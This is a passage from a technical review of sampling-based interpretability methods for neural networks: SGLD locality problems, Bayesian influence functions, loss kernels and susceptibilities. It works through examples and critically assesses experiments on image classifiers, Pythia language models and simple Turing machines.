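| γ = 100, nβ = 636, η = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, η = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 1,700, η = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 1,700, η = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 | 7.24 |
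| γ = 10⁶, η = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

With the standard settings, a typical weight moved by three to seven times its own size, and every chain ended with clearly different predictions. The noise causes nearly all of this movement. It spreads each weight by about √(ηs) after s steps, or 0.04 after 160 steps at the smaller step size. In any one step, the loss gradient is only a few thousandths as large as the noise, so raising nβ to 1,700 left the displacement unchanged.

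A longer chain wouldn't solve the problem, because it would carry unconstrained weights farther from w*. With γ = 100, the pull alone lets such a weight spread to a standard deviation of 0.1, more than twice what the chain reached in 160 steps.

The loss of 0.81 in the first row is a problem because it is lower than the trained model's loss. The gradient pushes in a consistent direction while the noise doesn't, so the chain fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings. As a result, the estimated learning coefficient was negative in at least 21 of the 24 combinations, though a true learning coefficient can't be negative. At the larger step size, the chains for the full model and the MLP block diverged.

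Ji and colleagues conclude that a pull strong enough to keep the draws close to w* makes the loss gradient negligible, so the chain samples only the prior, meaning the Gaussian cloud around w* that the pull would produce without any data. They calculate that holding the displacement to 5% of the typical weight size takes a γ of about 700,000, 7,000 times the standard value. At nβ = 636, the data would then noticeably narrow the draws only in directions where the average loss has a curvature of around 1,100 or more.

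Losses still vary together within such a cloud, but to a first approximation their covariance is just the gradient product divided by γ, for the same reason that very strong damping turns an influence function into a gradient product. The sampler would therefore use a lot of compute to produce the simplest attribution score.

### Imposing the limits on the draws

Ji and colleagues conclude that tuning the chain can't keep it local, so they restrict the sampling directly. They change one component at a time and measure each change relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. They also replace the loss on the true next tokens with the KL divergence K from the trained model's own predictions. Since K is zero at w* and can't be negative, the sampler can no longer lower the loss by moving away from w*.

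They then draw random displacements from a Gaussian with standard deviation r and give zero weight to any that break the limits. At r = 0.025, all 256 draws stayed within the limits for 99.96% of the combinations of component and checkpoint. That share fell to 88.5% at r = 0.1 and 52% at r = 0.2. Each remaining draw gets a weight of e^(−τK), where τ takes the place of nβ. This importance weighting works as long as the weights are fairly even. If τ is too high, a few draws get almost all the weight and the average becomes unreliable.

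The experiments use Metropolis sampling for some higher values of τ. The sampler proposes a new displacement and computes K on the whole fixed batch. If K falls, it accepts the proposal. If K rises by Δ, it accepts with probability e^(−τΔ) and otherwise stays where it is. At τ = 1,000, a rise of 0.001 has a 37% chance of acceptance, and a rise of 0.005 has a chance of less than 1%. The accept-or-reject step removes the error that finite steps cause in SGLD. With r = 0.1 and τ = 1,000, all 288 sampling runs passed tests for agreement among four independent chains. In a wider sweep, many runs failed these tests at τ of 100,000 or more, and the chains for MLP blocks left the permitted region at r = 0.4.

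Because this remedy keeps the sampler close to w*, sampling reveals little that the Hessian wouldn't, at least for these components and this task. Within the limits, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At r = 0.025, its average differed from the value predicted by curvature alone by a median of 0.04%.

SGLD doesn't always lose the local geometry, since Hitchcock and Hoogland recovered known coefficients in deep linear networks with the same kind of Gaussian pull. Ji and colleagues tested only one language model on one artificial task, using plain SGLD. Kreer and colleagues report better results from RMSProp-SGLD, and in most of their language-model experiments they varied only the attention weights. Their draws may have stayed closer to w*, but we can't tell without measured displacements.

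Distant draws can also be informative. In a larger sweep with an even weaker pull, Ji and colleagues compared the chains' average losses with how well the network represented the distance to the last unmatched bracket. The two rose and fell together during training (partial rank correlation 0.46), a relationship that none of the strictly local measurements showed. But it almost disappeared for changes between neighboring checkpoints. Leaving the early draws out of the average nearly doubled the estimates but barely changed the order of the components (correlation 0.994).

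A covariance from such draws is best read as the model's response to large random damage to its weights, with some correction from the data. It may still show which inputs depend on the same weights, but this no longer follows from the theory of low-loss sets, so it has to be established by testing the covariances directly.

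## Covariance between losses: influence of examples and similarity of inputs

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) of a training text on a query is the negative covariance of their losses over the local posterior. It equals the rate at which the query's average loss changes as the text's weight grows.

### From a reweighted example to a covariance

With β = 1, the local posterior gives each weight setting w a probability proportional to

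exp(−s₁ℓ₁(w) − … − sₙℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Raising sᵢ by a small amount δ multiplies this expression by exp(−δℓᵢ(w)), which is approximately 1 − δℓᵢ(w). The probabilities must still sum to 1, so we divide by the average of this multiplier. If E stands for an average over the original posterior, the new average of φ is

(E[φ] − δE[ℓᵢφ]) / (1 − δE[ℓᵢ]) ≈ E[φ] − δ(E[ℓᵢφ] − E[ℓᵢ]E[φ]).

The last bracket is the covariance of ℓᵢ and φ, so

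BIF(i, φ) = dE[φ]/dsᵢ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ).

For example, suppose there are two possible weight settings, each with probability 50%. At the first, ℓᵢ is 1 and φ is 3. At the second, ℓᵢ is 2 and φ is 5. The covariance is 0.5. Raising sᵢ by 0.1 favors the first setting, which fits example i better, and lowers the probability of the second to 47.5%. The average of φ falls from 4 to 3.95, a rate of −0.5 per unit of sᵢ.

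For other values of β, the derivative is −β times the covariance. This factor is the same for every example, so it doesn't change a ranking, and Kreer and colleagues leave it out of their definition.

The derivation doesn't require w* to be a minimum or the Hessian to have an inverse. The formula comes from earlier Bayesian statistics, and Kreer and colleagues adapted it to the neighborhood of a single trained network. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' terms, it is a mean influence, with the local posterior replacing the distribution over training runs.

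### How the draws replace the inverse Hessian

Although nobody has to compute the Hessian, it still affects the BIF through the spread of the draws. If the total loss is quadratic around w*, the draws follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix (H + γI)⁻¹. If the losses on the text and the query are also roughly linear over the range of the draws, then

−Cov(ℓᵢ, φ) ≈ −∇φ(w*)ᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(w*),

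which is the damped influence function. Without the pull toward w*, the same argument gives the ordinary influence function, provided H has an inverse.

We can check this in the three-point example, with data 1, 2 and 6 and w* = 3. Without the pull, w has mean 3 and variance 1/3. Writing w = 3 + d, the loss on 6 is 4.5 − 3d + ½d², and the loss on 2 is 0.5 + d + ½d². The linear terms contribute −1 to the covariance, and the quadratic terms contribute ¼Var(d²) = 1/18. The BIF of 6 on the loss at 2 is the negative of this covariance, 1 − 1/18 = 0.944, while the influence function gives 1. With γ = 1, the variance of w falls to 1/4 and the BIF is 0.719, compared with 0.75 for the damped influence function.

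The difference of 1/18 exists because the BIF describes a distribution rather than a single point. Giving the point 6 more weight moves the center of the distribution toward 6, which raises the loss on 2. But it also makes the distribution narrower, and that slightly lowers the average loss on 2. In general, this second effect is

−½ tr(H_φ H⁻¹ Hᵢ H⁻¹),

where H_φ and Hᵢ are the Hessians of φ and ℓᵢ, and tr (the trace) adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. It shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. With 1,000 copies of each point, it is 18,000 times smaller than the main term.

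The trace term matters more when the query's gradient is zero. If the query is the point 3, the classical formula gives every training point an influence of 0. But the BIF of each training point is −0.056, because any additional point narrows the distribution around 3. In a large network, the trace adds contributions from a huge number of directions, so we can't infer the term's size there from the three-point example.

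Replacing the Hessian with draws doesn't solve the problem of perfectly flat directions. In the earlier model with loss (u + v)² and a new example ½(u − 1)², the influence on u was 50.1 at γ = 0.01. The BIF is also 50.1, because only the pull toward w* keeps the draws from spreading without limit along the flat direction.

The BIF has an advantage when a loss has no curvature at its minimum but still rises away from it, as u⁴ does. For this loss, the damped influence of the same new example on u is 1/γ, or 100 at γ = 0.01. The BIF is 0.34, because the loss itself limits how far the draws spread.

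The BIF is still a derivative, so it can be far off for large changes. In the three-point example without a pull, it predicts that removing 6 will lower the average loss on 2 by 0.944. The average actually falls by 0.292, from 0.667 to 0.375.

### Predicting retrained image classifiers

Kreer and colleagues tested the BIF on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9 of about 2 million weights. They chose variously sized sets of training images and computed each image's influence on all 10,000 test images. Then they retrained the network from scratch on 100 random subsets of each set, each with 10% to 70% of the set's images, and computed the LDS. They repeated the whole procedure five times with different random seeds.

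The BIF and EK-FAC had the same average LDS within the margin of error. The BIF scored slightly higher on small sets and slightly lower on large ones. Both did better than the gradient product and the single-model version of TRAK.

The scores varied substantially between seeds, but the BIF, EK-FAC and the gradient product stayed close to one another within each run. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples. Part of the reason may be that the model they studied was trained for eight passes through the data, but the retrained models for only one.

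According to the formula in their appendix, they correlate predicted and actual losses across the test images for each subset, whereas the usual LDS correlates them across subsets for each query. Their values may therefore not be comparable with those in other papers, although the comparison between methods within the experiment is still valid.

Kreer and colleagues think the BIF's small lead on small sets could come from its sensitivity to features of the loss surface beyond curvature, but they can't rule out errors in EK-FAC or some more mundane difference. The settings are also a reason for caution, because with γ at 10,000 and nβ at 200, the data noticeably narrow the draws only in directions where the average loss has a curvature of around 50 or more.

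### A weaker result on a language model

The BIF did worse than both alternatives in a second test on the language model Pythia-14M. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the model for one pass on each of 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 sequences from English Wikipedia, each 1,024 tokens long. They compared predicted and actual losses on 256 other sequences. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for the gradient product and 0.110 for the BIF.

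The standard deviations are between 0.109 and 0.125. If they describe variation across the 100 subsets, the averages are accurate to about 0.01 and the gap is real. The BIF's score is also the best from a wide search over sampler settings. Someone with a fixed model couldn't choose settings this way, because evaluating each choice requires retrained models.

Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling and expect better samplers to close it. This is reasonable, because with a strong enough pull and enough draws, the BIF becomes a gradient product over the weights that the sampler varies, so under ideal sampling it should be able to match that method. But their sampler took at most 1,200 draws. Even if these were independent, a correlation near zero would have an error of about 0.03, and successive draws from a chain aren't independent.

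The restriction to attention weights may also contribute, since a gradient product over more of the network might do better.

The abstract of the ICLR 2026 paper describes the results on predicting the outcome of retraining as state of the art. That description fits the image test, where the BIF tied with EK-FAC, but not the language-model test.

### Comparing images and single tokens

For larger models, where retraining would take too much computation, Kreer and colleagues inspected the top-ranked examples. On Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the BIF and EK-FAC often ranked similar images highest. Both ranked the same training image as most influential for three of the four test images shown in the paper.

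However, the methods sometimes gave opposite results on whether an image helps or hurts. For a photograph of a lemon, images of oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. Images of oranges may help the model recognize fruit in general but make it harder to distinguish lemons from other fruit, and the BIF's settings may have been too coarse to detect the second effect. They propose testing this by varying β and γ.

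For a language model, a sampler can store the loss on each token separately, so one set of draws gives a score for every pair of tokens. Kreer and colleagues did this for Pythia-2.8B, using correlation instead of covariance.

The most strongly correlated tokens often had related meanings. "She" was correlated with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives". Since the words in each pair look different, the model must treat them alike for some reason other than spelling. But no retraining test confirmed that training on one token in a pair changes the loss on the other.

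Scores for longer passages were less informative. Kreer and colleagues ranked 400 training texts by their influence on an AI assistant's answer about its objective function, taken from Grosse and colleagues' study. Neither EK-FAC nor the BIF produced a clearly meaningful top three. The BIF's top texts mostly shared common tokens with the answer, such as full stops and the word "to". Kreer and colleagues suggest that the small set of texts and the size of the model may be partly responsible. Summing many token scores can also hide relationships visible in individual token pairs.

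### The loss kernel

Adam and colleagues use the same covariance, without the minus sign, as a measure of similarity:

K(x, y) = Cov(ℓₓ, ℓᵧ).

A large positive value means that changes to the weights that raise the loss on x tend to raise the loss on y. The loss kernel is the matrix of these values for all pairs in a set of inputs. It treats training examples and queries the same way, so the inputs can include images or texts that weren't used in training. The diagonal contains the variance of each input's loss, and R is the corresponding correlation.

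If two tasks use separate weights, the covariance between the losses on their inputs should be zero. The total loss is then a sum of two functions with no weights in common, and the term that pulls the weights toward w* splits in the same way. The local posterior is therefore a product of two distributions, one for each task's weights, so the draws for one task's weights are independent of the draws for the other's.

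Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks are separated so neatly. Even in a simple case where two losses share a weight, their correlation depends on the strength of the pull, γ. For example, two weights a and b might give losses of a² and (a + b)² on two inputs. When β is 1 and γ is 0, a and a + b vary independently, so the losses have a correlation of 0. The correlation rises to 0.08 at γ = 1 and 0.49 at γ = 100. The pull acts on a and b separately, so when it is strong, a and b vary almost independently and the shared a makes the losses correlated.

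### Addition and division modulo 97

To test the kernel on data with a known split between tasks, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97, where numbers that differ by a multiple of 97 count as equal. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which counts as 1. Each operation had its own set of tokens, and the network reached perfect training accuracy on both.

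They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. They then used 1 − R as the distance between inputs and mapped them with UMAP, an algorithm that places points on a plane so that near neighbors stay close together. Addition and division formed separate clusters, and a small third cluster contained the divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero.

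Adam and colleagues also separated the tasks fairly well using a single number per input. They measured how much each input's average loss rose over the draws, then projected these values onto their main direction of variation. The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which is the probability that a random input from one task gets a higher value than a random input from the other, was 0.931 (chance is 0.5). Since the calculation uses average losses, it doesn't directly measure how well the covariances separate the tasks.

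The result agrees with the prediction for separate mechanisms, but the test is easy to pass. The operations have different tokens, so changing the weights that encode an addition token has no direct effect on division. Adam and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know the network's internal mechanisms well enough to say whether it keeps the tasks in separate weights.

### A map of ImageNet

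The second experiment used the Inception-v1 classifier and 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Images with highly correlated losses often had similar textures, shapes or content. On the UMAP map, animals and objects formed two large regions with fruit and vegetables between them. Smaller groups included dogs, birds, insects and musical instruments.

Losses on images with the same label can be correlated simply because the last layer has separate weights for each label, so noise in these weights raises or lowers all of those losses together. Adam and colleagues recovered the labels perfectly from an untrained network after just ten sampling steps, so they prevented images with the same label from being neighbors on the map.

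They also compared the kernel with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy (for example, terriers are under dogs, and dogs are under mammals). For each image, they took the 30 most correlated images with different labels and measured how often these shared a category with it at a given level of the hierarchy. They divided this by the rate for random pairs. The ratio was above 1 and was higher for images with more specific labels. It peaked at middle levels of the hierarchy, because even random pairs often share a very broad category, and very narrow categories have few members.

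At low γ, correlated images often had similar colors. As γ rose, color mattered less and the WordNet categories mattered more. The kernel stabilized between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500, and kernels computed with different high values of γ were nearly identical.

This stability makes the results easier to reproduce, but it may have a simple explanation. With a strong enough pull, the correlation of two losses becomes the cosine similarity of their gradients, regardless of the shape of the wider low-loss region. Kernels at different high values of γ would then agree. Comparing the map with one based on gradient similarity would show how much the sampling adds. Adam and colleagues instead justify their kernel by its connection to singular learning theory.

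The variances on the diagonal can help identify mislabeled images. Adam and colleagues trained another Inception-v1 with 1,000 mislabeled images, which the network had to memorize. The variance of the loss averaged 2.14 for these images and 1.11 for the others. Using the variance alone to pick out the mislabeled images gave a ROC-AUC of 0.958. The variance is probably higher for mislabeled images because memorizing a label requires precise weights, while the network can classify correctly labeled images using features that many other images share.

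### Correlation, cause and origin

Adam and colleagues stress that the kernel reveals correlation rather than causation. Two losses can vary together because the network processes both inputs with the same mechanism, or just because the inputs share a label, as in the untrained network. Even in the first case, the covariance doesn't show where the mechanism is or what it computes. Finding that out takes a direct intervention, such as switching off part of the network and measuring both losses.

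The derivation of the BIF does describe a causal effect, which is the exact response of the posterior average to a change in an example's weight. But ordinary training doesn't sample from the posterior, so experiments have to establish whether real training would produce the same response. The tests on ResNet-9 and Pythia-14M gave different results.

We also cannot tell from the covariance where a behavior came from. It is symmetric, so swapping a text and a query does not change the score. If two pages contain the same text but the developer trained on only one of them, they still get the same score, because their losses are equal at every draw.

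### Influence at successive checkpoints

If the developer saved checkpoints, some of the training history is accessible. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) computed the BIF at a series of checkpoints, centering the sampler on each in turn. They expected influence to change as the model learned, and possibly to switch between helpful and harmful.

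Their argument considers a posterior divided between an old solution U and a new solution V, with probabilities π and 1 − π. Let aᵢ and aⱼ be the changes in the average losses on i and j between U and V. Then

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within U and V + π(1 − π)aᵢaⱼ.

Suppose both losses are 1 lower in V than in U. The last term is 0.09 when U has 90% of the probability, rises to 0.25 when the two solutions are equally probable, and then falls as V becomes more probable. If one loss is 1 lower in V and the other is 1 higher, the term is negative. A transition can therefore cause a peak in influence or reverse its sign. The effects are largest for examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions.

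This reasoning applies directly to a posterior that covers both solutions. A sampler that stays close to one checkpoint may never reach the other solution, in which case the last term disappears. The sign can still change, because the covariance within U may differ from the covariance within V.

Lee and colleagues tested the predictions on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then one mammal from another. Early on, giving the dog more weight improved the network's performance on the sparrow, since both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, giving the dog more weight made performance on the sparrow worse. This resembles the proposed explanation for the lemon and the oranges, with the coarse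 and fine distinctions appearing at different times.

They then retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses at each point in training with those of the original run. The differences in loss followed a pattern similar to the BIF's. This agreement is partly due to selection, because the results shown use the sampler settings that correlated best with retraining. But the correlation varied smoothly with the settings, and damped influence functions at the same checkpoints showed a similar pattern. So the change in influence is probably a real property of this network, though the BIF isn't the only way to detect it.

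In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data at different points in the 10,000-pass run. Removing it around pass 3,000 hurt learning about the cat the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. The BIF of the dog on the cat was also at its extremes at these times. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier.

Such reversals are a problem for methods that add up effects over training. If an example first helps and later hurts, the two contributions can cancel even if both are large. In the three-point example, TracIn's products at the two checkpoints were 12 and −3, so they partly cancelled. Lee and colleagues note that a total can still correctly summarize the overall effect, but that it doesn't show when the example mattered.

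Each BIF score in a series is still a sensitivity, since the sampler doesn't account for which examples training has already used. Lee and colleagues treat an unseen example as having a weight of 0, so its score describes what would happen if training began to include it. The score may be high at a checkpoint long before the model first trains on that example.

They also applied the method to Pythia-14M, grouping tokens by their role in a text and averaging the correlations between groups. One group contained tokens that complete a repeated sequence, such as a B after an A when "A B" has already appeared. Attention heads that continue such sequences are called induction heads. The influence between these tokens began to grow around training step 128, seemed to peak around step 30,000 and then declined. Lee and colleagues note that this matches an earlier study of when induction heads form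 in Pythia models. Opening and closing brackets had a positive influence on each other very early in training, but it soon became negative as the model learned to tell them apart.

The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition in detail, so Lee and colleagues trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They measured the losses on random sequences whose second half repeats the first. The correlation between losses on the repeated parts of different sequences rose suddenly, while correlations involving the unrepeated parts did not. Similar words can't explain the rise, because the sequences share no tokens with each other. A standard measure of induction in the attention heads began to increase shortly before the correlation rose.

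Finally, they gave repeated patterns more weight during training. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the heads were beginning to form than it did earlier. The result supports the idea that the effect of data depends on when the model trains on it.

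## Susceptibilities: how components respond to data

The loss kernel can show that a network treats two inputs alike, but not which part of the network is responsible. A susceptibility helps locate that part by replacing one of the two losses with a measurement on a single component, such as an attention head. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is the change in a material's magnetization under a weak magnetic field. In a neural network, a small shift in the training data takes the place of the field.

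### The definition, step by step

Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility of a component as follows:

1. Hold all other weights at their trained values and measure how much the model's loss rises when the component's own weights change. If L̄ is the average loss per token, this measurement is φ(w) = L̄(w) − L̄(w*).
2. Choose some other data, such as computer code, and replace a fraction h of the training distribution with it.
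3. Average φ over the local posterior for the mixed data.
4. Find how fast this average changes as h rises from zero, and divide by nβ.

Nobody has to mix the data in practice. The argument behind the BIF applies here too, so draws for the original distribution are enough:

χ = −Cov(φ, L̄′ − L̄),

where L̄′ is the average loss on the other data. For a single token t in its context, the formula becomes

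χ(t) = −Cov(φ, ℓₜ − L̄).

The susceptibility to a whole dataset is the average of χ(t) over its tokens. For the training distribution, this average is zero, because replacing data with more data from the same distribution changes nothing. A token's susceptibility is therefore relative to the average token in the training distribution.

For example, suppose the local posterior contains only two equally probable settings, the trained weights and a version with one head's weights changed. The data consists of three tokens, X, Y and Z, in equal shares. Changing the head raises the average loss by 0.2, so φ is 0 at the trained weights and 0.2 at the changed ones.

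| Token | Change in its loss when the head is altered | Change relative to the average | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.020 |
| Y | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.005 |
| Z | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.015 |

We can check the value for X directly. With nβ = 1, shifting 10% of the data toward X lowers the probability of the altered setting from 50% to 49%, because that setting predicts X badly. The average of φ falls from 0.1 to 0.098, a rate of −0.02.

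Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value to mean that the head "expresses" the token, or helps to predict it. Changes to the head that hurt the model overall also make the token less probable. They interpret a positive value to mean that the head "suppresses" the token, perhaps by predicting something else. This fits X and Z, but not Y. Altering the head also makes Y harder to predict, but by less than average, so Y's susceptibility is positive. A positive value can therefore mean that a head makes a token harder to predict or just that it helps less than usual.

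They also warn against comparing the sizes of susceptibilities between datasets, because the scale of h is arbitrary. The same h is a bigger change when the shift is toward very unusual data than when it is toward data that resemble the training set.

### What the measurement can detect

Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, derive a formula for these values when the Hessian is invertible and nβ is large. For most choices of φ, the susceptibility is approximately the influence function divided by nβ. That term contains the gradient of φ, so if φ is the rise in loss, the term is zero at a minimum and only a smaller term of order 1/(nβ)² remains. The smaller term depends on how the curvature of the token's loss compares with that of the average loss, and on the third derivatives of the average loss, which describe how its curvature changes.

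Elliott and Murfet set the curvature part aside because it averages to zero over the data, and conclude that the patterns Baker and colleagues found are direct evidence of third derivatives. This seems too strong, since the curvature part can average to zero and still differ between tokens. Suppose a model has one weight and two equally frequent tokens, with losses ¾w² and ¼w². The average loss is ½w², which has no third derivative. Yet with nβ = 1 and no pull toward w*, the susceptibilities are −0.25 and +0.25.

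The assumption that the gradient is zero is also an idealization, because training rarely ends exactly at a minimum. Even a small leftover gradient could matter, since the influence-function term shrinks more slowly than the others as nβ grows. In singular models this expansion fails altogether, though the covariance formula still holds.

### Response matrices

A response matrix has a row for each token or dataset and a column for each component. Elliott and Murfet used a standard model of a magnet to illustrate how such a matrix can reveal structure. The model is a 20 × 20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. They removed some sites to form a wall that divided the right half into an upper and a lower room, both open to the left half. They placed two probe spins in each of the three regions and computed each probe's covariance with the total spin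 of every region.

Each probe had a covariance of 25 to 41 with its own region. Covariances between the two rooms on either side of the wall were at most about 1. In the left half, the upper probe had a covariance of 15 with the upper room and 3 with the lower room, while the lower probe had 4 with the upper room and 13 with the lower room. The matrix thus showed the layout of the grid through fluctuations alone.

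How clearly the covariances reveal structure depends on the temperature. In a similar grid whose wall had a small gap, a probe's covariance with its own side was more than 25 times its covariance with the far side at an intermediate temperature. Near the critical temperature, where correlations extend across the whole grid, the ratio fell toward 1, so the covariances barely revealed the wall. Some choices of β and γ could similarly hide structure in a neural network.

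### Known heads in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the 16 heads of their small transformer. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, legal opinions and scientific papers, and computed every head's susceptibility to every token.

Baker and colleagues then ran principal component analysis (PCA) separately for each layer. PCA finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a matrix. Each principal component gives every token a score and every head a loading, and heads with similar loadings respond alike along that component.

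| Principal component | Share of variance, first and second layer | Main contrast among tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% and 99.1% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
| 2 | 1.8% and 0.4% | Word endings against repeated sequences | The induction circuit against all other heads |
| 3 | 0.7% and 0.1% | Mainly closing brackets | Five heads, including three known to match brackets |

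In this model, the induction circuit consists of two induction heads in the second layer and three heads in the first layer that give them information about the current and previous tokens. All five had positive loadings on the second principal component, and the other eleven heads had negative loadings. The same separation appeared in models trained from four random seeds.

The evidence for the bracket heads is weaker. Another head on the same side seems to specialize in phrases that pair a verb with a particle, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that its role is unclear.

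These groupings rest on very little of the variation, since the second principal component explains only 0.4% of it in the second layer. Baker and colleagues read the dominant first component as evidence that the model has learned to divide text into words. Part of that component may come from how they estimate susceptibilities. For most of the formula, they use draws in which only one head varies, but they average ℓₜ − L̄ over draws in which the whole model varies. This adds the same token-dependent number, multiplied by a constant for each head, to every head's result. Tokens whose losses rise most when the whole network is disturbed then get higher values in every column.

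The shared pattern also makes signs harder to interpret. It is positive for repeated sequences in all heads, so even the induction heads would tend to appear to suppress the sequences they help to continue. They appear to express these sequences only when compared with the other heads.

Susceptibilities can be compared with the results of ablation, which switches off a head and measures the effect. The labels for the induction and bracket heads come partly from ablations in a 2024 study of the same model by George Wang and others, so the susceptibility groupings match the ablation results on which heads belong together. However, three researchers worked on both that study and the susceptibility paper, and they knew the labels when they interpreted the principal components. For individual tokens, Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change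 in its loss after ablation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information. But the correlation would also be low if the individual values were mostly noise, so the agreement on groups of heads and the repetition across seeds are better evidence.

### Programs with a known structure

In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested susceptibilities on programs whose internal structure is known exactly. They studied 38,019 simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between five states, and then accept or reject the string. All the machines correctly accepted the test strings that contain an A or a 0, but they reached their decisions in different ways.

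A machine's instructions are normally fixed, so Snikkers and colleagues let the machine misread each one with some probability. These probabilities act as the weights, and each instruction is a component. Each row of the response matrix corresponds to an input string.

In some machines, accepted and rejected strings pass through separate intermediate states. Snikkers and colleagues prove that two blocks of the response matrix then have rank at most 2, so every row in a block is a mixture of the same two patterns. One block shows how the instructions for states that only rejected strings reach respond to accepted strings, and the other shows the reverse. The estimated matrices agreed with this theorem. In this set of machines, only those with separate paths had low rank in both blocks.

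They also prove that symmetry in a program produces symmetry in its matrix. Swapping A with 0 and B with 1 throughout a machine's instructions moved the machine to a mirror-image position in the principal component plot.

Because the machines give identical answers on the test strings, the differences between their matrices must come from how they compute those answers. This is stronger evidence than finding recognizable groups of heads. But an individual instruction is a much finer component than an attention head, and there is no complete list of correct structures to check a language model against.

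### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

Rows of the response matrix can also show which tokens a model handles similarly. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed 780,000 rows for Pythia-14M, using 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

They first rescaled each head's column and subtracted each row's average, which removes the pattern shared by all heads. They then connected every token to its 45 nearest neighbors, with stronger links between closer tokens. The clustering algorithm looks for sets with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a set's links that lead outside it. It repeats these steps:

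1. Pick a random token as a starting point.
2. Rank the tokens around it by how often a random walk visits them, with a small chance at each step of returning to the start. The ranking usually covers about 10,000 tokens.
3. Go down the ranking and stop at the point where the set collected so far has the lowest conductance.
4. If the set includes more than 99% of the ranked tokens, discard them as part of the dense main body of the data. If it has fewer than 20 members, discard the starting token as isolated. Otherwise, record the set as a cluster.
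5. Remove these tokens as possible starting points and begin again, until fewer than 0.1% remain.

The algorithm found 510 clusters. One contains 7,071 prepositions, another contains 1,737 variable names at the start of equations, and another contains 60 dashes used as separators. Other clusters contain months and seasons, opening brackets in multiple-choice questions, and parts of HTML tags.

The clusters are more informative when they don't follow the spelling of the token. An asterisk belongs to one group of clusters when it means multiplication and to a different cluster when it marks italics. Opening and closing quotation marks also belong to separate clusters. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject, and so do the letters h, u, y, o and w when they follow a multiplication sign.

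Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters using modes, the basic patterns in a decomposition of next-token probabilities. For example, suppose a full stop is always followed by either a capitalized word or a line break. One mode describes how common the two are overall, and another describes the contrast between contexts that favor one or the other. Apart from a constant, a token's row in the response matrix is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, with weights that depend only on the data. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar rows, and so should two tokens that differ only in a mode to which the model doesn't respond.

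This plausibly explains why clusters form, but nobody can check directly that a given cluster corresponds to a mode, because computing the modes would require the true probabilities of all continuations in natural language.

As an independent comparison, Gordon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a network's internal activity instead of its weights. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on tokens from other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The autoencoders came from the larger Pythia-70M, since none were available for Pythia-14M, which may have affected the match rate. The test is also weak for clusters that contain only one kind of token, because almost any method can detect a particular token. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading much into the percentage.

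### Model size, sampling and labels

Gordon and colleagues recomputed the links using susceptibilities from larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters from Pythia-14M still had a conductance well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. So the same tokens remain close together in models up to 100 times as large. But clustering the larger models' own susceptibilities produced only 241 to 358 clusters, although these models presumably distinguish more patterns. The sampling may be noisier, or the clusters may blur together as the model responds to more modes at once. All of these models belong to one family trained on the same data, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for the largest current models.

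Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality their main limitation. They used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so the data noticeably narrow the draws only in directions where the average loss has a curvature of about 10 or more. Gordon and colleagues used nβ = 3 for Pythia-14M, which raises this threshold to about 100. In other directions, the pull toward w* limits each weight's spread to about 0.06. That is more than the 0.04 that substantially changed Pythia-1B's predictions in Ji and colleagues' tests, so the susceptibilities may partly describe the response to random damage.

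*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that estimates of susceptibilities approach the correct values as the amount of data grows. This result justifies using a finite dataset in place of the true distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that a short SGLD chain samples the posterior correctly.

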